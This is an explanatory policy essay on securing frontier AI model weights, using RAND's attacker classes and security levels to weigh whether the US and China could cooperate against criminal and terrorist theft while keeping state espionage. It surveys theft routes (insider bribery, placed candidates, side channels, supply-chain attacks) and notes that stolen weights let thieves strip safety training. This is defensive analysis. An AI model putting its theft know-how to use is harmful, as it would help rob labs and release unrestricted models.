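# Securing frontier AI labs against criminals and terrorists but not against the strongest states

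## Attackers, protection levels and what spy services have at stake

Frontier AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each model is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Preventing a criminal gang or a terrorist group from copying it is demanding but largely familiar security work. It is far harder to stop a leading intelligence service that has made the theft its top priority.

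The distance between those two jobs has prompted the idea that rival states, above all the United States and China, might help each other, or agree in parallel, to reach the first standard but not the second. Labs in both countries would then be harder for criminals and terrorists to rob, while each government kept its means of spying on the other. This idea, which can be called "tiered cooperation", assumes that attackers differ enough for a defence to stop the weaker ones and still let the strongest through. It also assumes that spy services would lose something real if defences got better than that.

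### Model weights and what a thief gains

A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it has learned. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts them using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the model's outputs are right more often. The standard work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote in 2024 for RAND, an American research organisation, after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

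Producing the weights is the expensive part. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and he may be able to infer it from them. RAND puts the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), so $1,000 buys roughly 150 million words of output. Running it would be somewhat harder for an amateur than that price suggests, because a file measured in terabytes does not run on a laptop and he would have to rent or own a rack of specialised chips.

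Theft of a model's weights is more worrying than a criminal opening a paid account, because the developer can still restrict what an account holder does. The model runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can log each request, block the dangerous ones, limit how many a customer makes and close the account. Developers also train their models to decline certain requests. People do get round these controls, but they have to keep doing so, and the developer can fix each weakness as it is discovered. Once the weights are stolen, these protections no longer hold. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training, and that the developer no longer has any control over who uses the model or for what. The stolen copy also cannot be recalled. RAND (2024) counted one case, arguably two, in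 which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

This applies only to models that developers keep closed. Once a company has published a model's weights, guarding its own copies achieves nothing. Algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make training work better, are also worth stealing. Thiergart worried about these because they can fit into a few lines of code and are even harder to guard than weights. RAND's study deliberately left them out.

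Different attackers have different reasons to steal a model. A criminal would want one that helps with fraud or hacking and never refuses. A terrorist group would want help with weapons, including biological ones. A commercial rival would save the cost of training, and a disgruntled employee may only want to do damage. A rival state has the most reasons, since it can use the model, study it to speed up its own research, and learn what the other side is able to do. It may also want access in order to sabotage a competitor's models, a temptation Thiergart expects to rise steeply as AI takes over more of AI research. A government with capable labs of its own may well value a lab's secrets and a foothold in its systems more than the weights themselves, so "weight security" is not the same as security against spies in general.

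### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), on a scale from one to five. The budget in each row is the maximum for one operation.

| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking equipment |
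| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from hacking to human spying and physical operations | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
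| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each class describes an operation, so the same organisation can run operations of different classes. A capable hacker group that makes a low-priority attack is running an OC2 operation, and an experienced hacker who attacks targets at random is running only an OC1 operation. A leading spy service mostly runs OC4 operations, and RAND estimates that each of the top cyber nations can mount more than 100 of these a year. OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most.

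From OC3 to OC4, staff and budget both grow tenfold, so the budget per person stays at $100,000. From OC4 to OC5, staff again grows tenfold but the budget grows a hundredfold, which raises the budget per person to $1 million. These figures probably understate a state's resources. RAND notes that states build their tools and footholds once and reuse them many times, so one more attack costs far less than developing it from nothing. A gang that raised $10 million would still lack a state's wiretaps and legal cover. RAND also describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum, and there is no natural gap between an excellent criminal group and a mediocre spy service.

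OC3 is the most mixed class and the one that matters most for tiered cooperation. It includes famous criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, and insiders, who have legitimate access and either steal or help an outsider to steal. RAND puts one resentful researcher with no budget in the same class as ten professionals with a million dollars because it judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

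Other researchers have adopted the scale. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses it as a reference point, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) pairs the lower classes with everyday crimes. In its examples, an OC1 amateur tries to deceive an office by email, an OC2 thief buys stolen passwords, and a small OC3 syndicate spreads ransomware, hoping to earn about $100,000 from each victim. RAND's figures measure capacity, so they don't establish whether a gang that normally earns $100,000 a victim would spend ten times as much on a single lab.

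### Five levels of protection

To each class RAND matches a security level, SL, with the same number:

- SL1 can likely stop amateurs.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional but opportunistic attackers.
- SL3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading spy services.
- SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

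Each level adds its own measures to those of the levels below it, from strong passwords at the bottom to specially isolated hardware near the top. The definitions depend heavily on the word "likely", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of AI companies' published safety policies, fairly objects that nobody has turned it into a probability. Two labs could therefore both claim SL3 while one expects to stop nine syndicates in ten and the other only six.

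The lower tier, protection sufficient against criminals and terrorists, corresponds roughly to SL3, and the top tier is SL5. Framing the choice as "terrorists or top spies" overlooks SL4, which lies between them. A lab that stops at SL3 is exposed to routine state operations as well as the rare billion-dollar one. RAND's description of OC4 also includes many foreign intelligence agencies, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing to stop at SL3 would leave labs exposed to a fair number of other governments.

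### Where the labs stand

Labs do not announce their security level, and outside estimates are scarce. One comes from Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. On 30 May 2025, she estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few advanced ones were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and that some others were at much lower levels. She did not believe the labs could withstand a state that had made them a priority target.

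She stressed that this estimate was her own judgement. She knows the companies, but she also leads an effort to raise their security, and the estimate is now a year and a half old. She was speaking mainly about American labs, so it is little help with Chinese ones.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, quotes one developer's policy as tying several misuse risks to security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", and marks this wording down as vague. A lab's actual security may be better or worse than its policy requires, but a published target of SL2 is below the lower tier because SL2 by definition does not cover insiders or organised crime.

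If Thiergart was about right, most labs had not yet fully reached the lower tier in mid-2025. An agreement to stop at SL3 would then have required them to strengthen their security.

### What a spy service stands to lose

Intelligence equities are what a spy service stands to lose from better security, or from sharing advice about security. They come in three parts.

The first thing spy services could lose is access to targets. Suppose a service has hidden a small device in a foreign data centre, or software in a foreign company's network, and reads what passes through. If the company learns to search its premises and machines properly, the service loses that access. Such access is common. RAND cites Washington Post reporting that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, and adds that most intrusions by advanced attackers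 go undetected for years.

Spy services also have secret methods at stake. A service may, for example, have worked out how to reconstruct what a computer is doing from the faint signals it gives off. The method keeps its value for as long as other people think it impossible or have never thought of it. RAND has collected many examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or even decades before anyone else discovered them. Advising others on defence can do a service as much harm as having its method exposed, because an expert who tells a rival to shield a certain cable has more or less revealed what the expert's own service can do with an unshielded one.

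The third part is known flaws. A zero-day is a weakness in software or hardware that the maker has not yet found or fixed. A service that knows of one in a widely used server program can enter every organisation that runs the program. If it warns the maker, the maker issues a fix, and the service can no longer use the flaw to enter any of them, including those unrelated to AI.

A government loses none of its access abroad when it hardens its own labs with methods it doesn't share. It loses access when it helps a rival's labs, when its advice reveals what it can do, or when a fix at home reaches the rival through products both sides use. So equities are mainly a reason against *sharing* the top tier of security, and much less clearly a reason against building it at home.

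Outsiders can hardly tell how large these stakes are in the case of AI labs. Many of the national security experts interviewed for RAND's report said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any estimate based on known cases will therefore be too low, and only the services could say by how much.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

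The American and Chinese leaders met three times between May and November 2026, and AI risks came up each time. At the first meeting, a summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to the language of tiered cooperation when he described a planned protocol on AI on 14 May. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two sides would set out best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent also said it was of the utmost importance that the United States keep its lead, and he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead.

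"Exploiting" a model could mean stealing its weights and running a copy, or misusing an account. Preventing theft requires secure labs, and the choice of a security level arises only there. Preventing misuse requires checking customers and monitoring what they ask the model. The context of Bessent's remark leans slightly towards misuse. Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious flaws in the software of banks and other companies, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt financial markets, though they could do that with a stolen copy or through an account. The remark does fit tiered cooperation in covering only non-state actors. Bessent was not proposing that the two governments protect their models from each other.

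The next step came in September, when Chinese leader Xi Jinping met President Trump at the White House. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarised the fact sheet that the White House released on 25 September. The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the administration prefers to call "super intelligence", with the next meeting by November. They would also open a channel for communicating about incidents. It remained unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

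Bessent gave some details of the agenda in a New York speech on 10 November. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

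Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Trump, however, warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

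Back in Washington the next day, the American side claimed more. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when talks on them would start. No written statement after the meeting mentioned the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

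In the following days, attention shifted to trade and chips. The US had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips just before the summit. On 24 November, China extended its pause on mineral export curbs. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interpreted this as a wish to preserve the truce for now. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

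This record contains little about weight security. Neither Berkowitz's account of the September fact sheet nor the Reuters account of Bessent's November speech mentions guarding weights or a level of protection. The recurring subjects are testing before release, human control and warnings about incidents, which concern models that behave dangerously and governments that misread each other rather than theft. The May protocol comes closest to a commitment on theft, but its wording leaves open whether Bessent had theft in mind.

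The two governments have named non-state actors as a shared danger but have not settled what their labs should be able to withstand. If they do address the security of model weights, can they limit their cooperation to the lower tier of protection, and would that limit last?

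## What separates terrorist-proof from state-proof security

Whether cooperation can stop at the lower tier depends on what a lab does at each level. RAND's lists of measures are benchmarks for a lab's own security team to start from, and RAND did not intend them as a certification standard.

### SL3: taking access away from people

A lab at SL2 keeps its weights encrypted on servers and off employees' laptops, though Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own machines. To reach SL3, the lab keeps every copy under central control on dedicated machines. Staff use the model through a narrow software interface that lets them run it but makes the weights hard to copy, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. A resentful employee, or a criminal who has taken over an employee's account, can then use the model but has trouble stealing the weights.

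RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

An SL3 lab may keep its weights on systems connected to the internet. It checks each device that joins its network and does not trust users or machines just because they are inside it. It also maintains two independent layers of defence, so an intruder who knows of a secret flaw in one still has to get past the other. Under RAND's recommendations, the lab keeps an inventory of its software, expects its suppliers to be about as secure as it is, and considers security when buying hardware, including air conditioners.

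The remaining measures deal with people and buildings. The lab runs a programme to detect insider threats, keeps its data centres guarded or locked at all times, and has them searched for intruders and hidden devices. It plants decoys that no honest user would touch, so any contact with one raises an alarm. It also pays an elite outside team, given access to its designs and code, to attack it and to play the part of a disloyal employee.

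### SL4: no longer trusting ordinary software

At SL4, the lab has to assume that its attacker knows of many flaws that the lab doesn't, and uses methods that may be years ahead of public knowledge. It therefore stops relying on software or general-purpose hardware wherever a failure would expose the weights.

One measure is to isolate the weight storage and cap, in hardware, how fast data can leave it. The cap works because the model file is far larger than the answers the model sends out. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take about 230 days to leave. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it extremely useful and said it need not hamper legitimate work, while others said it was ineffective and could not be applied without badly hurting that work. A lab with millions of customers sends out a great deal of text, which makes a tight cap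 harder to set.

The lab also adopts confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area where it does the calculation. Someone who controls the rest of the machine then can't simply read them. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for production, and it still seems to be unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field needed most. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Several of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but both items were already on RAND's list two years earlier.

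Other SL4 measures limit what an intruder can do unnoticed. Specialised hardware handles every connection to the outside, a delay gives reviewers time to check sensitive requests, and hardware protects the logs from tampering. The lab audits the code inside its devices. It bans unauthorised devices near the weights, adds guards, and shields the storage against eavesdropping and the simplest ways of reading a machine's stray signals. It occasionally tests its employees' integrity. It also vets its investors, who can press for access that outsiders can't get.

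State-proof security also requires a security team that includes people who have dealt with intelligence agencies. The team searches for unknown flaws itself and repeatedly tries to steal the lab's own weights. The number of independent security layers rises to four. RAND warns that these measures sacrifice far more productivity and convenience than those at lower levels.

### SL5: cutting the weights off

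At SL5, weights that are not serving customers stay on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters the room unsupervised, and the rules on moving data are strict enough that even someone with approved access can't carry much of it out. The lab has no way to recover a lost encryption key, because a thief could use any recovery method too.

The lab has key hardware components formally verified, with engineers proving mathematically that each one does what its design specifies. It masks signals and timings that could show an observer what the machines are doing. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an exceptionally reliable source. Physical and personnel rules match those for the American government's most closely held secrets, and executives and others who handle sensitive material get personal protection. The number of independent layers doubles again, to eight.

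These measures make ordinary work difficult. When something breaks on the isolated network, an engineer is not allowed to plug in a laptop to find the fault, even if customers are waiting. RAND says more research is needed on how a lab would serve customers at SL5, and Thiergart listed as an open question whether such a lab could keep running its models for users at all.

### Time, money and government help

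RAND's chapter on the security levels gives no price or date for any of them, but says that cost and effort rise significantly with each level and that parts of SL5 may take years. The more specific figures are rough and come from people who want labs to reach SL5.

A company can reach SL3 mostly by spending its own money on known methods. Several of the requirements come from public American government documents, so one government could recommend them to another without revealing any secrets. This is a practical argument for tiered cooperation, but it weakens quickly at higher security levels.

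There is no public cost estimate for SL4, though companies may get there alone. According to Thiergart, SL5 is the only level that requires industry and government to build the solution together. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, thought that companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and a few of them to SL4, but not to SL5. A company that paid for SL5 on its own would fall behind competitors that didn't.

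In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Ladish, citing RAND's interim report, said some of the necessary research might take up to five years. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but stressed that this number was not well calibrated. A later proposal by RAND study authors for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars to build. It called for a government programme to prepare the tools over two to three years. The government would own the centres, and would start with small prototypes that run models but do not train them.

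Much of the government help would have to come from spy agencies. IFP's proposal would have the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command test the labs' defenses every quarter by attacking them with the methods a rival state would use. It also asks the government to release technology that protects hardware against tampering, and acknowledges that Washington has held some of it back in the past because it is sensitive. Washington is unlikely to share this technology with Chinese companies if it has hesitated to share it with American ones.

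### Which attacks only states can mount

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories and scores how likely each of the five attacker classes is to succeed with each. The scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points.

To produce the scores, RAND first asked experts for estimates, then circulated tentative scores for comment, and finally held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The scores represent the rough middle of expert opinion, not a calculated average. RAND discarded any claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attacker already known to have carried it out.

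An attack counts as a success here if it merely brings the thief closer to the weights. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company at SL1, and that if an attack was aimed at a particular defence, the company had that defence. So the scores are more useful for comparing attackers, and can't be read as the chance of robbing an SL3 lab. The table below averages RAND's scores within each category, starting with the category in which the gap between OC3 and OC5 is widest. The averages give every attack in a category equal weight, although some attacks are surely more important than others.

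| Category | Kinds of attack | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | 5 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
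| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

The strongest states are only slightly better than criminals at misusing passwords and accounts, because criminals are already very good at it. States have a much larger advantage in human spying, physical access and reaching data that is not on an ordinary network. These depend on trained agents, legal cover and patience, which a criminal syndicate can't easily acquire.

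The average score for human intelligence combines attacks with different gaps between OC3 and OC5. Bribery and extortion score 4 for OC3 and reach 5 only at OC5, while placing a candidate in a job at the lab, or using leverage over the organisation itself, scores 1 for OC3 and 5 for OC5.

Nine of the 38 attacks score 1 for OC3 and more than 1 for a state. These are the clearest routes into a lab that a leading state can use and criminals or terrorists cannot. The nine are placed candidates, organisational leverage, hidden weaknesses deliberately built into security products, reconstruction of a model from its outputs, stray signals, evasion of physical access controls, penetration of protected hardware, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND counts eight in its text, probably because it leaves out military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5.

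That leaves 29 attacks at which the best OC3 attacker has more than a 20 per cent chance of succeeding against an ordinary company. A routine state operation (OC4) has such a chance at 37, and a top-priority one (OC5) at all 38. If the threshold is raised to 60 per cent, the counts are 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. On these numbers, a leading state differs from a syndicate more in how many attacks are likely to succeed than in the kinds it can attempt.

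The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Their opinions also varied most on human spying, physical access, suppliers and unusual access to data, and these categories include most of the attack routes open only to states. The estimates used to place the lower tier are therefore firmer than those behind any claim about the tiers above it.

### One lab, three attackers

Suppose a lab has fully implemented SL3 and has a model worth stealing. RAND did not test such a case, so what follows is an inference from its definitions, lists and scores.

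A criminal syndicate will probably start with an employee, and may well succeed in taking over his account or bribing him. But the account gives access only to the narrow software interface, and copying the weights requires a colleague's approval. If the syndicate knows of an unreported flaw, it can get through one layer but must still get past the other, while the monitoring system has time to detect unusual activity. The defences should hold unless two employees conspire or the lab has forgotten an old copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server.

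A leading spy service on a routine operation faces the same interface and the same approval rule, and both still slow it down. They offer less protection against this attacker, though, because it may already know of an exploitable flaw in each. It can also intercept communications, and RAND gives it about an even chance of placing its own candidate in a job or evading physical access controls. The lab has neither a hardware cap on outgoing data nor confidential computing, since both belong to SL4. Monitoring may still catch the intruders, and a service with a hundred other operations that year may then try elsewhere. Even so, the lab should not expect to keep such an attacker out.

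When the same service makes the lab a top priority, probably none of the SL3 defences holds for long. In RAND's table, placing candidates, applying leverage to the organisation and evading physical controls each have a better than 80 per cent chance of success. A service that can put one person in the lab can try to put in two, and if it succeeds, the approval rule fails as well. SL3 still makes the operation slower and more expensive, with more chances of discovery.

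### The test for a line at the lower tier

Any route into a lab that is open to criminals and terrorists is also open to leading states, because RAND defines each class of attacker as having all the abilities of the classes below it. Terrorist-proof security closes these routes, while state-proof security must also close the routes that only states can use. This distinction lasts only as long as criminals and terrorists can't use the state-only routes.

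A "route" here has to mean a kind of attack together with the skill and resources that make it work against a defended lab. For example, a syndicate and a spy service can both use unknown software flaws, but only the spy service is likely to have enough of them to get through several layers of defense in a row. Chaining that many flaws is a state-only route, even though criminals use the same kind of attack. The nine attacks above are therefore only the most obvious part of the remainder.

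A lab that was secure against criminals and terrorists last year can fall below that standard this year without changing anything. This can happen if a state's tool leaks, or if new technology gives a gang the skills of a spy service, because criminals or terrorists can then use an attack route that only states could use before.

"Out of reach" must also mean a lower chance of success than RAND's score of 1 allows, because that score covers any chance up to 20 per cent. RAND placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it stops. SL3 may therefore include no defence against an attack that a syndicate could carry out successfully one time in ten. If ten syndicates each tried it independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65 per cent.

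Even if a lab could keep out criminals and terrorists without keeping out the strongest states, those states' spy services would still lose some access. They use easy routes when they can, since stealing a password takes fewer resources than running an agent and reveals less about the service. Every route open to criminals and terrorists (C) is also open to states (S), so a lab that closes the routes in C also shuts out any spy service using them. Tiered cooperation leaves states with only their harder ways in.

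### SL4 as a place to stop

If criminals are gaining on states, that is an argument for aiming one level higher, at SL4. A lab at SL4 already has defences against most of the attack routes that only states can use, so it has a margin if some of those routes spread to criminals. It can also stop most routine operations by lesser intelligence agencies. Ladish said SL4 might be enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list of targets. Leading AI labs probably rank higher than that, and he expected the top states to give them high priority.

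Spy services would lose much more if labs stopped at SL4 than if they stopped at SL3, because most of their operations are routine. Washington and Beijing could each still mount a very large operation against the other's labs, but would lose most of the everyday ones. Advice on SL4 would also reveal more about what states can do than advice on SL3, since several SL4 measures exist only because states have particular abilities.

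Governments would therefore do better to pursue SL4 in parallel than to help each other reach it. Each could push its own labs towards SL4 without sharing methods, and could still exchange advice about SL3. The technology is an obstacle for now, since in 2026 Gekker and colleagues still listed confidential computing as something to implement. SL4 also makes researchers' daily work inconvenient enough that a lab will hesitate to adopt it before its competitors do.

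### Revisions since 2024

Two pieces of work have extended the scheme, and both affect what a line at the lower tier would mean.

The SL5 Task Force is writing a standard for the top level. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it will cover digital, physical, insider and supply chain security against the most capable states. The first version deals mainly with work that has to start years ahead, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing organisational skills. Its drafters argue that labs which want the option of SL5 in 2028 or 2029 have to start now, because they can't add these things quickly later. A government that chose the lower tier and later wanted the upper one would therefore wait years for it, unless it had begun the preparations in the meantime.

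The other extension, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques that RAND's first study left out. It proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five attacker classes, and lists 44 kinds of attack, compared with 38 in the first study. An insight may be in code, in a document or in someone's head, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal it. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight.

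ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary company practice. ISL3 adds formal classification and compartments, controls on insider risk, divided networks and checks on suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, a lab may need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could require government support and years of preparation. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by more than they could tolerate.

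An agreement that covered only weights would leave a lab's insights exposed to spies. A lab could guard its weights at SL5 but its insights only at ISL2, and a rival intelligence service might be satisfied with the insights. To keep criminals and industrial spies away from both, the lower tier needs SL3 for weights and something like ISL3 for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection, so two governments would have to work that out for themselves.

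### Whether any level is state-proof

Some of RAND's experts said that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. Past breaches of American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft support the experts' doubts, since all of them had invested heavily in security. RAND also assumed that the attacker would be a foreign thief working in secret. A lab is in a much worse position if its own government is willing to use its powers against it, and security measures will do little to stop a military takeover.

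This is a good objection to the word "state-proof", but it doesn't show that the upper levels are useless. Ladish thinks that advanced states can get into almost any target, but that each attack takes enough effort to make them choose targets carefully. Defences that increase the effort required still reduce the number of thefts, even if they don't prevent them all.

At the other extreme, some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 list was already enough to stop every attacker. Tiered cooperation depends on both groups being wrong. If SL3 stopped everyone, helping each other reach it would end the spying that the limit was supposed to preserve. If nothing stopped a top-priority operation, the two governments could help each other well beyond SL3 and lose many routine means of spying but keep the most important ones.

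## The case for cooperating only up to the lower tier

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument for tiered cooperation. It has to be reconstructed from people who each hold a part of it and were often writing about something else. In full, it would run roughly like this:

1. Both governments fear what terrorists or criminals could do with a frontier model.
2. The measures at SL3 are enough to stop such groups from stealing one.
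3. These measures are already public, so a government that advises a rival on them reveals little about its own spying.
4. The best spy services can still get past SL3, so each side keeps its most valuable access.
5. Each side can therefore cooperate without trusting the other.

The first premise has many supporters in both countries. The second rests on RAND's definition of SL3, and the third on how much of RAND's list comes from public documents. Almost nobody states the fourth openly, perhaps because officials who know what access they have to foreign labs don't write about it publicly.

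### A fear that both sides express

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of four essays, is the fullest joint statement of the first premise. The writers belong to an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. Kyle Chan, who wrote the lead essay, worries most about biological weapons, because a model without safeguards could guide a non-expert through getting the materials and making a pathogen. He proposes that the United States and China set common limits on what models will tell users about cyber, chemical and biological attacks, so that a group refused by one country's models can't turn to the other's. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, and to set up an emergency line for cases such as a terrorist group attacking one country and making it look as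 if the other had done it.

Zheng Lefeng, one of the two Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, comes closest to the logic of tiered cooperation. He sees the aim as restricting what non-state actors can obtain, which doesn't require either country to hold back its own AI. He partly models this on nuclear non-proliferation rules, because they made governments responsible for controlling the firms and people in their territory. But AI is far cheaper and more widespread than nuclear material, so he doubts that two countries can do this alone.

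Qi Haotian, the other Chinese contributor, thinks cooperation is feasible if it deals with specific problems, moves in small steps and doesn't obstruct economic development. He also warns that models, staff, cloud services and open-source tools constantly move between states and non-state actors. This complicates tiered cooperation, which depends on the two kinds of attacker being separate.

Michael O'Hanlon is the least hopeful of the four. He thinks Chan's proposals make sense, but expects such efforts to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose and don't use advanced technologies against each other. Tiered cooperation instead assumes that two powers can work together to keep terrorists out of their labs while each keeps breaking into the other's. If O'Hanlon is right, the scheme could fail for political reasons even if the security works well. He ends by urging China and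 Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence within most readers' lifetimes, which suggests he has a high degree of shared purpose in mind.

None of the four essays discusses the theft of weights or what spy services would lose, and Chan's proposals mostly concern models that people use through an ordinary account. The essays therefore support the fear in the first premise, but they don't show that either side wants to act on it by securing labs.

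*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compared documents from the two countries and found common ground on preventing theft. In the United States, an order by President Biden, which President Trump has since revoked, and a set of voluntary commitments together asked developers to report who held the weights of certain powerful models and how they guarded them. In China, several labs raised the possibility of model theft in a 2021 industry report, and the technology company Tencent later described measures against internal leaks.

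In one version of his May proposal, reported by the news site Semafor, Bessent wanted best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", which also points more to theft than to misuse.

Chinese officials and scholars use similar language. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called misuse by non-state actors the clearest opening for early cooperation. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the dialogue with Brookings, noted that the chair's statement at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July had urged cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks. She thinks the main obstacles are political and would like Washington to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting.

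### Advice that gives little away

RAND's SL3 list is public, so a Chinese lab's head of security can already read it. This supports the third premise, because the safest advice to share is advice the other side already has, but it also makes it unclear what cooperation would add.

The published lists leave out what labs and governments have learned from experience. A lab that has required two people's approval for sensitive actions could tell others how researchers tried to get round the rule and which version they tolerated. A government could warn labs that a gang is offering money to their employees. Sharing this kind of information would be more useful than a checklist, without revealing how a spy service would break in.

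*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) proposes a similar limit. Each lab's own security measures have to stay confidential, but rivals could develop common frameworks for securing weights. The paper's suggestions include joint research on cryptography for very large model files and standard interfaces for the hardware that protects them. Some of this research belongs above SL3, since RAND introduces specialised hardware protection for weights at SL4. Published research could therefore take both countries' labs past the lower tier, even if neither government intended it.

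There is a precedent for making a rival safer. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The parallel with tiered cooperation is close, because these locks could stop a rogue officer from firing a Soviet missile but did not protect the Soviet Union from American missiles.

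The same commentary also gives reasons for caution. Sharing the locks with China and Pakistan proved much harder, partly because experts had not built up contacts beforehand. American officials also feared that safer weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness. Similarly, if Beijing trusted a Chinese lab's security more, it might give the lab military work that it would otherwise have kept elsewhere.

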